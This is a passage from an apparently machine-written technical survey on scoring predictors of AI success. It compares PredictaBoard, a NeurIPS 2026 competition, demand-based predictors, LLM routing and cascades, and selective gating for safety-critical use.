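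The main score is coverage at fixed risk, at error tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent. A pair scores well only if it accepts many questions and the model gets most of them right, so a model that always fails can't rank first. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered scoring by decision cost, but the cost of rejection differs between applications, which makes a standard benchmark harder to design. They report three tolerances because the acceptable error rate also differs between applications, and they summarise the whole range with the area under the accuracy-rejection curve.

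### What PredictaBoard found

Most of the 492 pairs performed slightly above or below chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. None of the four ways of representing the text was consistently best. XGBoost had worse Winkler scores than logistic regression, a sign that it was poorly calibrated.

Lucky guesses may explain some of the weak results. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and one of the 41 models has only 410 million parameters. If a model gets 12 per cent of the questions right and guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, most of its right answers are lucky, and the previous section's formula for lucky guesses gives a best possible AUROC of 0.59. For a model that is right 75 per cent of the time, the best possible AUROC is 0.98. This is consistent with Pacchiardi and colleagues' finding that AUROCs were high only for accurate models. But guessing can't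 explain why the best predictors of the strongest models reached only about 0.7.

Coverage was good at a tolerance of 20 per cent, fell sharply at 10 per cent, and was close to zero for every pair at tolerances below 5 per cent. An AUROC of 0.7 would produce a drop like this. The table shows calculated coverage, not PredictaBoard's measurements, for a model with 75 per cent accuracy, the highest in the study. The calculation assumes that the scores of successes and failures follow normal curves of equal width.

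| Error tolerance | Coverage with an AUROC of 0.7 | Coverage with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 94% |
| 10% | 24% | 83% |
| 5% | 3% | 79% |
| 1% | Almost 0% | 76% |

At a 20 per cent tolerance, the model is already almost accurate enough, so the predictor has to remove only a few failures, but at 5 per cent it has to remove nearly all of them. The last column shows that a perfect predictor could still accept over three-quarters of the questions at a 1 per cent tolerance, so the models' accuracy was not the main obstacle.

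The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance. In one example, one pair had more coverage than another at a 20 per cent tolerance but less at 10 per cent.

Coverage was lower on BIG-Bench Hard, and calibration worsened most. Different pairs ranked highest, and Pacchiardi and colleagues take this as a hint that the best predictors on MMLU-Pro may not generalise best. Part of the change in ranking was unavoidable, because the leading pair on MMLU-Pro at a 20 per cent tolerance used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has no BIG-Bench Hard results.

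Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at that pair's most extreme mistakes. The five wrong answers with the highest predictions were to short questions, many of which seemed straightforward. The five right answers with the lowest predictions were to very long questions, many about law or engineering. The predictor seems to have rated long, technical questions as hard. That approach is reasonable, but it can't identify the simple-looking questions that the model gets wrong.

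### Later work on the same problem

The models in PredictaBoard date from 2024 or earlier, and its project page lists no results beyond the original experiments. Two other papers test related kinds of prediction, but neither is a direct successor.

*RPRA* (2026) asks language models to predict, before they answer, how well a separate judge model will rate the answer. Prediction quality varied widely between datasets. Reasoning models often did better, while smaller models typically did no better than random guessing. The researchers therefore gave each model a "report card" of its past results on different datasets. The report card gives the model its base rates, which a simple predictor would also need for a fair comparison.

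*PIE* (2025) predicts partial-credit scores for long answers. Because these scores can fall between 0 and 1, it uses the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to numerical outcomes. Predictors based on the model's confidence had a typical error of 0.14, and their performance levelled off after as few as 16 graded examples. Asking a language model to grade the answers without a reference worked poorly.

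### The NeurIPS 2026 competition

NeurIPS (2026) chose the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition as one of 16 competitions for its 2026 conference. AIMS, a Stanford University research group that studies how to measure AI, organises the competition and sets out the rules in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*. Under these rules, a model counts as a different system if its test harness (the software that runs it), harness version or level of reasoning effort changes.

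Entrants submit a program that estimates a system's probability of success on a question without running the system. The program receives the text of the question, with any tools involved, and a text description of the system, including its name, developer and release date. It doesn't receive the system's answer or internal activations. It may use pretrained language models but not web search.

AIMS randomly assigned whole benchmarks to training or testing, and keeps the test benchmarks private. This is a harder test than holding back some questions from a benchmark used in training, because the predictor can't learn beforehand how difficult the test benchmarks are.

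The program can learn from a small number of graded examples, or labels, during the test. For each combination of system and benchmark, AIMS reserves half of the questions for scoring and draws labels from the other half. The program makes its predictions with 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 labels. Entrants can let AIMS pick the labels at random or write their own rule for choosing them. If they write a rule, the questions arrive one at a time, and the program must either reveal the outcome of each question or skip it permanently. The scored questions are the same for every number of labels, so a program can't improve its result by using up the hard ones as examples.

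The main score is the area under the learning curve, which plots the Brier score against the number of labels. If Bₙ is the Brier score with n labels,

Brier ALC = 0.1 B₀ + 0.2 B₁ + 0.2 B₃ + 0.2 B₇ + 0.2 B₁₅ + 0.1 B₃₁

A lower Brier ALC is better. The weights come from plotting the scores against log₂(n + 1), which spaces the six label counts equally, and joining them with straight lines. Predictions made with three labels or fewer get half of the weight, compared with 16 per cent on a linear axis, so the logarithmic scale strongly favours programs that do well with few labels. In AIMS's example, the Brier score falls from 0.22 with no labels to 0.09 with 31, and the Brier ALC is 0.140.

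AIMS calculates the Brier ALC for each combination of system and benchmark, then averages the results with equal weights. This stops a benchmark with thousands of questions from dominating the result.

Expected calibration error (ECE), with ten equal-width bins, appears only as a diagnostic because it depends heavily on sample size. This is sensible because a combination may have as few as 40 scored questions, or four per bin if the predictions are spread evenly. With one attempt per question, a perfectly calibrated program would have an average ECE of about 0.16 by chance.

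A low Brier ALC doesn't show that a program can distinguish between questions. Suppose the success rates of the combinations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a program ignores the questions. After seeing s successes among n random labels, it predicts (s + 1)/(n + 2) for every question.

| Labels | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.176 | 0.172 |

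Its Brier ALC is 0.199, and the whole improvement comes from learning each system's average accuracy on the benchmark. This average is enough for many buyers of AI systems. Someone deciding which inputs to accept would also want the AUROC within each combination, or at least how far each program beats this simple rule.

AIMS gives practice scores during development, each computed on a new sample of at most 1,000 system-question pairs. A better practice score may therefore reflect an easier sample. The final evaluation uses the same hidden data for every team, and the organisers also grade the code and a technical report.

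AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026) announced an earlier round that opened in April, with winners due in September. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* gives a deadline of 20 November 2026 for the NeurIPS competition. Neither round appears to have had public results by early December, so it isn't yet known how well the best programs predict success on new benchmarks.

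### Predicting success from what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in 2026, offers some evidence on new benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, each on a scale of 0 to 5. An Olympiad-level proof, for example, would score much higher on quantitative reasoning than a basic arithmetic problem. A nineteenth feature measures how hard the question is to get right by guessing.

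For each of 15 language models, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was trained to predict success from these 19 numbers. It was tested on questions like those in its training data, on new tasks and on new benchmarks. The table compares the random forests' AUROC with that of two simpler predictors. One is based on a single difficulty rating from GPT-4o, and the other only on how guessable, unusual and time-consuming each question is.

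| | Familiar kinds of question | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 features | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Guessability, unusualness and time | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

These are averages over the models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The full predictor's ECE was 0.024 on new tasks and 0.038 on new benchmarks. (Two captions in the study's supplement give the results for new tasks and new benchmarks the other way round, but its other tables consistently show that new benchmarks are harder.)

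The detailed ratings outperform a single difficulty rating by 0.109 on familiar kinds of question, but by only 0.048 on new benchmarks. The AUROCs pool questions from many benchmarks, so some of the discrimination may come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. This is one reason not to compare 0.838 with PredictaBoard's 0.7, which comes from a single benchmark and different models.

Using DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o as the rater gave almost the same average results, with an ECE of 0.012 on familiar kinds of question. Predictions for reasoning models generally lost more accuracy on new benchmarks than predictions for other models did. The AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.802 for GPT-4o, but from 0.844 to 0.673 for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15. The average may therefore overstate how well the method predicts the success of newer systems that reason before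 answering.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that needs no trained classifier. It compares the model's ability aᵢ on each scale with the question's demand dᵢ, where ability is roughly the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. The formula converts each difference into a number between 0 and 1,

σ(aᵢ − dᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aᵢ − dᵢ))

and combines the 18 results with the guessability feature in a type of average that gives extra weight to the lowest values. A model that lacks one necessary ability is likely to fail even if it has all the others. The best version had an AUROC of 0.757, which is respectable for such a simple rule, but its ECE was 0.106. Its probabilities would need recalibrating before anyone used them to set a threshold.

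A language model trained directly on the questions ranks them almost as well as the demand-based predictor. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, which shares an author with the preprint, compares the preprint's predictor with a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On unfamiliar data, the demand-based predictor's AUROC was only marginally better, but its ECE was 0.022, compared with 0.075 for Llama. The main benefits of the demand ratings are therefore better calibration and an explanation of why a question is hard.

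Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. This figure may be an AUROC, since the predictor's AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.881 on familiar kinds of question. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88 per cent of predictions are right. Even if the figure is an accuracy, a predictor could get 71 per cent for GPT-4o by always predicting success.

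### What each design rewards

| | PredictaBoard | NeurIPS 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the system | The entrant | The organisers |
| What the predictor may use | The question and the system's internal activations | The question and a text description of the system |
| Test questions | MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard | Hidden benchmarks |
| Main score | Coverage at tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent | Brier score, averaged over six numbers of labels |

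An entrant can improve a PredictaBoard score with a better predictor, a more accurate system, or a system whose failures are easier to predict. This suits a user who can choose both the predictor and the system, but the score doesn't show which one caused an improvement. A model that gets 81 per cent of the questions right has 100 per cent coverage at a 20 per cent tolerance, even without a predictor. The o1 model succeeded on 84.3 per cent of the questions in the *Nature* study, so this tolerance may already be too loose to test predictors of strong models.

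Every team in the competition predicts the same systems, so a better final score has to come from better predictions. The score also depends on calibration, whereas PredictaBoard's coverage depends only on the ranking. However, the competition doesn't reward making a system more predictable, which is one of PredictaBoard's aims.

The *Nature* study also measures only prediction, but it reports discrimination and calibration separately. These separate scores show that its predictors stayed fairly well calibrated on new benchmarks but lost much of their ability to rank questions.

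### Strict tolerances, single attempts and old models

None of these tests shows whether a predictor is safe to rely on when an accepted error does serious harm. PredictaBoard's strictest tolerance allows one error in 20. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic risks call for much lower error rates, and they plan to add stricter tolerances. Stricter tolerances would also require more data. Even with no failures, certifying an error rate of 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence requires 2,995 accepted questions. That is over a quarter of the MMLU-Pro questions in PredictaBoard, some of which are needed for training.

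PredictaBoard's coverage figures are also somewhat inflated. It uses the outcomes of the test questions to find the lowest acceptable threshold, but a user has to set the threshold before knowing the outcomes. Picking the best of 492 pairs inflates the figures further. Setting each threshold on the validation questions, then reporting both coverage and selective risk on the test questions, would be closer to real use.

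The competition's main score is even less informative about strict tolerances, because the Brier score penalises overconfidence lightly. With only 40 scored questions, a single failure is 2.5 per cent of the total, so the results for one system on one benchmark can't establish a very low error rate either.

PredictaBoard records only one outcome for each model and question, so its data can't show how much of a predictor's error comes from randomness in the model's outputs. The competition scores every recorded attempt against the same prediction, so data with repeated attempts would make it possible to estimate the noise ceiling.

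The age of the models limits how far the results apply to current systems. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o is more than two years old, and o1 also dates from 2024. Newer systems make fewer mistakes on the same questions, and their remaining mistakes may follow different patterns. PredictaBoard's code can test new models, but someone has to publish the models' results on each question and train new predictors on them. The competition allows for new systems and benchmarks, including agents that use tools, and its scores with few labels directly measure how quickly a predictor can adapt to them.

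## Scores for routing and scores for safety-critical use

A *router* sends each input to one of several models. A *cascade* runs a cheap model first and *escalates* the input to a stronger one if the first model's answer looks unreliable. Routing can tolerate many more mistakes than safety-critical use, and a score that works well for one can be misleading for the other.

### What a router has to predict

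Suppose a correct answer is worth v to the user. A cheap model succeeds on an input with probability p₁ at a price of c₁, and a stronger model with probability p₂ at a price of c₂. The stronger model is the better choice when

v(p₂ − p₁) > c₂ − c₁

In a cascade, the user has already paid for the cheap model, so the right side is c₂. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the user has a fixed number of escalations, the best rule is to escalate the inputs with the largest p₂ − p₁. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) showed earlier that a cascade's accuracy depends on this difference. The cheap model's confidence is enough to decide when to escalate if the stronger model is equally likely to succeed on every input, but that is rarely true.

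Suppose a cheap model solves 60 of 100 questions, and a stronger one solves those and 10 more. If a perfect predictor of the cheap model's failures decides which questions to escalate to the stronger model, it escalates 40 and gains 10 correct answers, because neither model can solve the other 30. A perfect predictor of which questions only the stronger model can solve escalates just those 10. If the cheap model costs 1 cent per question and the stronger one 20 cents, both methods get 70 questions right, but the first costs $9 and the second $3. If the budget allows only ten escalations, the first method gains 2.5 correct answers on average, because its predictor doesn't distinguish among the 40 failures and the ten must be picked at random.

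AUROC for the cheap model ranks the wrong predictor higher. The predictor of failures scores 1, while the predictor of the difference scores only 0.625 because it gives the 30 unsolvable questions the same score as the 60 easy ones. AUROC for the stronger model is also misleading, since routing by a perfect predictor of that model's successes would escalate 70 questions to gain 10 correct answers.

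A router could combine separate predictors for the two models, but then the predictors need to be calibrated as well as good at ranking inputs. Suppose the predictions for an input are 0.6 for the cheaper model and 0.8 for the stronger one. Halving all of the stronger model's predictions leaves its AUROC unchanged, but its prediction for this input falls to 0.4, below the cheaper model's. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes routers that increasingly pick the most expensive model as the budget grows, even when a cheaper one would do, because small prediction errors decide the choice when models are nearly tied.

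### Estimating the difference without grades

Noorani and colleagues estimate the difference by comparing the models' answers. Their score for a single cheap answer is

P(a strong answer differs from the cheap one) − P(two strong answers differ from each other)

If the stronger model gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and the cheap model answered B, the score is 0.80 − 0.32 = 0.48. If the stronger model is guessing evenly among four answers, one of which is the cheap model's, the score is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so escalating is pointless. In tests on three benchmarks with at most 40 per cent of inputs escalated, choosing which inputs to escalate by this score gave higher accuracy than choosing them by the true probability that the cheap answer was right. But the score uses the stronger model's answers in place of the correct ones, so it favours escalation even when that model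 is consistently wrong and the cheap one is right.

Using uncertainty alone to decide which prompts to escalate can work little better than choosing them at random. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a language model judge that picks the best of several answers and can refer some prompts to a more expensive judge. Referring the 25 per cent of prompts where the first judge was least certain gave a score of 0.796, compared with 0.795 for a random 25 per cent and 0.834 for the best possible 25 per cent. The first judge was only slightly more likely to be right when it was confident, so its uncertainty was a poor guide to where a better judge would help.

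### When a cascade is worth it

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for what a confidence score adds to a cascade. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two models' accuracies. AUROC₁ measures how well the cheap model's confidence separates its own right and wrong answers, and AUROC₂ how well the same confidence separates the stronger model's. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gain in accuracy over escalating at random is

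a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

We subtract the second term because low confidence is a poor reason to escalate if the stronger model is likely to fail too. These are the values for the 100 questions.

| Predictor | AUROC₁ | AUROC₂ | Average gain over random escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model's failures | 1.00 | 0.93 | 3.0 points |
| Difference between the models | 0.625 | 0.43 | 4.5 points |

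Bouchard then tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks, with nine confidence scores. Bouchard chose the models and thresholds using half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half. Cascades of up to two models beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points on average.

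Simulated confidence scores helped explain this. When the scores had an AUROC of 0.9 for the current model but carried no other information about difficulty, adding a third model gained 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. Those gains disappeared when the scores also reflected how hard each question was for the other models, with the current model's AUROC still at 0.9. On MATH, this change raised AUROC for the later models' answers from 0.67 to 0.93 and lowered the gain over random escalation from 3.9 points to −1.1.

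Training a predictor on the difference between the models can improve a cascade. Two predictors used the same numerical summary of the question and answer, but one was trained on the cheap model's correctness and the other on the difference. The second gave two-model cascades a larger gain on four of the five benchmarks, including 7.3 points instead of 4.7 on the programming tasks in LiveCodeBench. When the input was token probabilities, the training target changed the gain by at most 0.6 points.

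### Cost-quality curves and RouterBench

Researchers usually plot a router's average accuracy against its average cost at several settings. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) reduces this plot to a single score, *Average Improvement in Quality* (AIQ). A user can reach any point on the line between two settings by choosing randomly between them for each input. The best such lines form an upper boundary, which stays flat wherever spending more doesn't help. AIQ is the average height of this boundary between a minimum and a maximum cost. Despite its name, AIQ measures average quality, without subtracting a baseline.

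In the example, the cheap model gets 60 per cent of questions right at 1 cent per question, and the stronger model gets 70 per cent right at 20 cents. Mixing them at random gives a straight line between those points, with an AIQ of 65. The cascade that predicts failures reaches 70 per cent at 9 cents and has an AIQ of 67.9. The cascade that predicts the difference reaches 70 per cent at 3 cents and has an AIQ of 69.5.

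Hu and colleagues call the best random mix of models the *Zero router*, and argue that a router is significant only if it beats this baseline. RouterBench contains 405,467 recorded results from 11 models. Two simple routers trained to predict each model's performance matched the best individual models at similar or lower cost. They didn't clearly beat the Zero router, with a higher AIQ on two datasets, about the same on two and a lower one on two. Simulated cascades did much better than the Zero router when the judge that decided whether to accept an answer had an error rate of up to 10 per cent. When the error rate was above 20 per cent, their performance could fall quickly.

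AIQ depends on which tasks and costs it averages over. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) notes that MMLU supplies 57 of RouterBench's 64 tasks, so an equal average over tasks would mostly reflect performance on MMLU. AIQ also gives equal weight to every cost in the chosen range, but router rankings can change with the importance of cost. In *LLMRouter* (2026), the router that ranked first on general language tasks when only quality counted ranked tenth of eleven when cost counted most. A user with a known budget should therefore compare routers at that budget.

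### Baselines and the oracle

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares routers with the best single model. Its measures include the largest relative gain in accuracy at any setting and the largest cost saving without a loss of accuracy. With 13 large models on ten datasets, the best routers gained up to 4 per cent in accuracy over GPT-5, or cut costs by up to 31.7 per cent. The commercial router OpenRouter, which chose from its own set of models, was 24.7 per cent less accurate than GPT-5. Both measures pick the best setting from the evaluation results, so they somewhat overstate the performance of routers with many settings.

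Being cheaper and slightly less accurate than the best model does not show that a router chooses well, because randomly sending some queries to a cheap model can do the same. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 queries and compared each with a random mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 at the same average cost. No router beat the mix, and the shortfall ranged from 1.0 point, which chance could explain, to 10.5 points. The result also held when the mix used only models available to the router being tested. Choosing two good models mattered more than routing between them, because Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus and cost 96 per cent less.

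Wang and colleagues also object to scoring routers by cost and accuracy, because this rewards routers for leaving the hardest queries to weaker models. In the item response model from the section on pooling, a strong model of ability 2 beats a weak one of ability 0 by 46 percentage points on a query of difficulty 1, but by only 4 points at difficulty 5, where both usually fail. Wang and colleagues think users would still want the stronger model to try these queries, so they propose rewarding routers for escalating them, though they call this a judgement that readers may reject. If both models' answers are equally useless, escalating is wasteful and the standard score correctly penalizes it. If the stronger model's failures are more useful or less harmful, it would be better to record that difference in the grades.

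Many studies also report how far routers fall below an *oracle*, which gets a question right whenever any of the models did. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five differed by an average of 0.22 points, but the best configurations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) explains that a router can't close all of this gap because each recorded answer is one random sample, so the oracle can beat any router that has to commit to one model. If nine models each have an independent 50 per cent chance on every question, the oracle gets 99.8 per cent right and the best router gets 50 per cent.

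Lu and colleagues checked this by taking the majority grade of ten answers from each model. On their nine-model benchmark, the oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 per cent, so luck in single answers explains little of that gap. But a majority grade counts a model that is right six times in ten as always right, so this oracle's accuracy may still be too high. The fair ceiling is the highest success rate among the models on each question, averaged over all questions. An evaluator should use some attempts to pick the best model for each question and other attempts to measure its success rate.

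They also measure *concordance*, the share of pairs ordered correctly among those where one model got a question right and another got it wrong. Routing needs this within-task comparison, but a fixed ranking of the models can score well on it without information about the question. Concordance also ignores price. The simplest router, which copies results from similar past questions, had a concordance between 0.665 and 0.887, about the same as more complex routers.

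### Gating where an accepted error does serious harm

A *gate* accepts an input or holds it back for a person. When an accepted error does serious harm, the gate can accept only the inputs with the highest scores. Similarly, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe RouterBench's aggregate as a tool for low-risk uses, and recommend coverage at a fixed risk when safety is important and the user can set a tolerance.

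Averages over all thresholds can be badly misleading. Suppose a system fails on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and two calibrated predictors rank the inputs by predicted probability of success. Predictor C puts 90 of the failures at the bottom and scatters the other 10 evenly among the remaining inputs. Predictor D puts 5,000 successes at the top and scatters all 100 failures evenly through the lower half.

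| | Predictor C | Predictor D |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0010 | 0.0098 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Coverage at a 0.2% tolerance | 99% | 56% |
| Coverage at a 0.05% tolerance | About 0% | 51% |

C is better than D on every general score, and also when the tolerated failure rate among accepted inputs is 0.2 per cent. At a tolerance of 0.05 per cent, C cannot be used, because about 0.1 per cent of the inputs it accepts fail however high the threshold is set. D could accept half of the inputs at that tolerance, but certifying that it meets the tolerance would take about 6,000 accepted inputs without a failure.

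Results at a loose error tolerance also provide very little evidence of how many answers a hospital could accept at one error in a thousand. With a target error rate of 15 per cent, Lin and Dong accepted 46.2 per cent of answers on a conversational dataset and 58.7 per cent on medical exam questions. Among the accepted answers, the average error rates were 14.3 and 13.8 per cent, or about one in seven.

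### Severe failures, new inputs and human reviewers

Selective risk counts a misspelt file name and a deleted database equally, as one failure each. If a human review costs $5, Chow's rule requires a predicted chance of success of at least 0.90 to skip review when a failure costs $50, and 0.9999 when it costs $50,000. A gate that handles both kinds of task therefore needs an estimate of the possible harm as well as the chance of success. The evaluator can record severe failures as a separate outcome with a much lower tolerance. Ordinary test sets may produce no severe failures, so the test has to include tasks that could cause them and run those tasks in an environment where a failure does no damage.

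A predictor that seems good on familiar inputs can be dangerous on new kinds of input. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports on a router that chose the right level of model for 78.7 per cent of familiar queries but only 39.2 per cent of medical exam questions. It sent hard queries to the small model 621 times and made the opposite mistake once. Even on familiar queries, always choosing the small model would have done slightly better, at 79.3 per cent. Sending a hard query to the small model is equivalent to a gate accepting an input on which the system will fail. An evaluator should therefore fix the gate's threshold on familiar data, apply it unchanged to new kinds of input, and report selective risk separately for each kind.

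Some inputs are new because people designed them to make a system fail. The survey of routing and cascading cites evidence that routers that choose a model by the query's category can send jailbreak attempts to weaker, less safe models. A score computed on ordinary queries wouldn't reveal this problem.

Reviewers' capacity can determine coverage before anyone chooses a tolerance. If 1,000 inputs arrive each day and reviewers can check 100, coverage must be at least 90 per cent unless some inputs go unanswered. The relevant score is then selective risk at 90 per cent coverage. If that risk is too high, the organisation needs more reviewers or fewer inputs.

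Reviewers also make mistakes, perhaps more when they are overloaded. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 inputs are failures. Reviewing the 100 lowest-scoring inputs covers 40 of them, and if reviewers miss a tenth of those, 14 failures get through. Reviewing 400 inputs might cover 48 failures, but if the extra work makes reviewers miss a quarter of them, 14 still get through. The final test should count failures after review, because selective risk is calculated only on the inputs that skipped review.

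### Which scores suit which use

| Use | Role | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Main | Accuracy at the user's budget, compared with a random mix at the same cost | Shows what the router adds to a good choice of models |
| Routing | Main | Value of correct answers minus price | Best when the user knows what a correct answer is worth |
| Routing | Secondary | AIQ | Summarises many budgets, including some the user may never have |
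| Routing | Secondary | Calibration and Brier score for each model | Comparing models requires probabilities on the same scale, but the score doesn't test the choice itself |
| Routing | Secondary | Concordance | Compares models on the same input but ignores price |
| Routing | Misleading | AUROC for one model | Rewards finding inputs that no model can solve |
| Routing | Misleading | Gap to a hindsight oracle | Includes lucky answers that no router could predict |
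| Safety-critical gating | Main | Coverage at the real tolerance, with an upper confidence limit on selective risk | Measures how much the user can accept and how strong the evidence is |
| Safety-critical gating | Main | Rate of severe failures among accepted inputs | An overall error rate hides differences in harm |
| Safety-critical gating | Main, if review capacity is fixed | Selective risk at the required coverage | The user can't choose a stricter threshold |
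| Safety-critical gating | Secondary | Logarithmic score and calibration above the threshold | Reveal overconfidence near 1, but depend on a few failures |
| Safety-critical gating | Misleading | AUROC, AURC and AUGRC | Average over thresholds that a cautious user would never choose |
| Safety-critical gating | Misleading | Brier score and overall ECE | A few disastrous predictions near 1 barely change them |

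A score that is misleading as the main result can still help diagnose a problem. For example, a low AUROC for the cheap model may explain why a cascade escalates so many easy questions.

### Why report a general-purpose score as well

Someone who publishes a predictor rarely knows every user's prices and tolerances. A predictor tuned for one tolerance may do badly at another, as C and D did, and a score covering the whole range can reveal this. Such a score also makes it easier to compare studies that chose different tolerances.

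AUROC and the Brier score also need less data. In the last example, they use all 100 of D's failures, while D's coverage at a 0.05 per cent tolerance depends on where the first two or three fall in the ranking. A developer who tries many small improvements and looks only at coverage at the strict tolerance could easily mistake chance for progress.

Readers may rank predictors by whichever score appears in every paper, so a paper about a specific use should put the score for that use first. The Brier skill score is a good general score to report alongside it, because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. Within-task AUROC is worth adding when there are repeated attempts. It is better still to publish the prediction, outcome and cost for every input, so that users can calculate the score for their own budget or tolerance.

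## Choosing a system by how predictable its failures are

A less accurate system can be the better choice if users can foresee its failures and avoid using it on those inputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two driving systems and argue that the less accurate one is safer. It always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night, so a person can take over after dark. The other performs better overall but fails at random, so the driver never knows when to take over.

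They also give an example with two question-answering systems, each with its own predictor. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two.

| | More accurate system | More predictable system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Brier score of its predictor | 0.132 | 0.029 |
| Brier score for predicting the base rate | 0.224 | 0.250 |
| Brier skill score | 0.41 | 0.88 |

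The second system is still far more predictable after correcting for the base rate. In the example, its pair also has more coverage at error tolerances of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, though the Brier score alone doesn't guarantee more coverage. A predictor could score 0.029 by giving a probability of 1 to every success and to failures that make up 2.9 per cent of all inputs. Those failures would be 5.5 per cent of the inputs it rates as certain successes, which is too many for a 5 per cent tolerance.

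### Where the choice changes

If the user must answer every input, the more accurate system is better because it makes 34 errors per 100 inputs instead of 50. If the user can reject inputs, the choice depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

Suppose that half of all trips are at night. A "night-blind" car completes every daytime trip but fails on 40 per cent of night trips, so its accuracy is 80 per cent. An "erratic" car fails on a random 5 per cent of all trips, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. The user can hand any trip over to a human driver, who we assume for now never fails. The table shows each car's average loss per trip under the policy that minimises it, counting each handover as a loss of 1.

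| Cost of a failure, in handovers | Night-blind car | Erratic car |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The night-blind car is the better choice when a failure is more than ten times as bad as a handover. If a failure is more than 20 times as bad, the erratic car is useless, because handing over every trip is better than letting it drive any. Similarly, with an error tolerance of 5 per cent the erratic car can take every trip, but with a stricter one it can take none, while the night-blind car can take the daytime half at any tolerance.

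In general, suppose one system never fails on the inputs its user accepts, but the user must reject a share r of all inputs, while another system accepts everything and fails at random on a share e. The first is better when one failure does more harm than r/e rejections. Here that threshold is 0.5/0.05, or 10. If the erratic car failed on only 0.1 per cent of trips, the threshold would rise to 500. Higher accuracy therefore shrinks the range of uses in which predictability decides the choice, but doesn't eliminate it. Rabanser and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway, accepting it only for models with perfect accuracy.

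### What the argument assumes

The argument for the night-blind car holds only if rejected inputs have a safe fallback. If human drivers fail on more than 10 per cent of the night trips they take over, the total failure rate exceeds the erratic car's 5 per cent. People may be a weaker fallback when they have already seen a wrong output. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) links inaccurate AI to bad decisions by its users in a study scenario. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate and twice as confident.

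The predictor also has to stay accurate in use. Suppose the user relies on a clock to tell when it is dark, and a tenth of daytime trips go through unlit tunnels, where the night-blind car fails as often as it does at night. The car then fails on 4 per cent of accepted trips, almost as often as the erratic car, and the user still has to hand over half of all trips.

Finally, rejecting an input has to do little enough harm compared with failing on it. For an ambulance, waiting for a human driver might be half as bad as a failed trip. Using the erratic car would then do a quarter as much harm overall as using the predictable one.

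### Predictable with which predictor?

The comparison also assumes that nobody can foresee the erratic car's failures. Suppose someone discovers that they all happen when low sun reflects off a wet road, which affects 5 per cent of trips. A predictor that recognises this glare would let the erratic car take the other 95 per cent of trips without a failure. The erratic car would then beat the night-blind car at every tolerance and cost in the table, although neither car has changed.

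Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a language model's errors can look random until someone finds a pattern in them, so the model's predictability depends on the best predictor available. In their experiments, the accuracy-rejection curve for GPT-4o varied substantially with the predictor. A ranking of systems by predictability therefore holds only for the predictors tried, and a system may rank low because nobody has yet studied its failures carefully.

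Running a system several times on the same input shows how much a better predictor could help. If the erratic car fails on the same trips every time, there may be a pattern to find. But if its failures vary under identical conditions, that randomness limits how accurate any predictor can be, a limit called the noise ceiling.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

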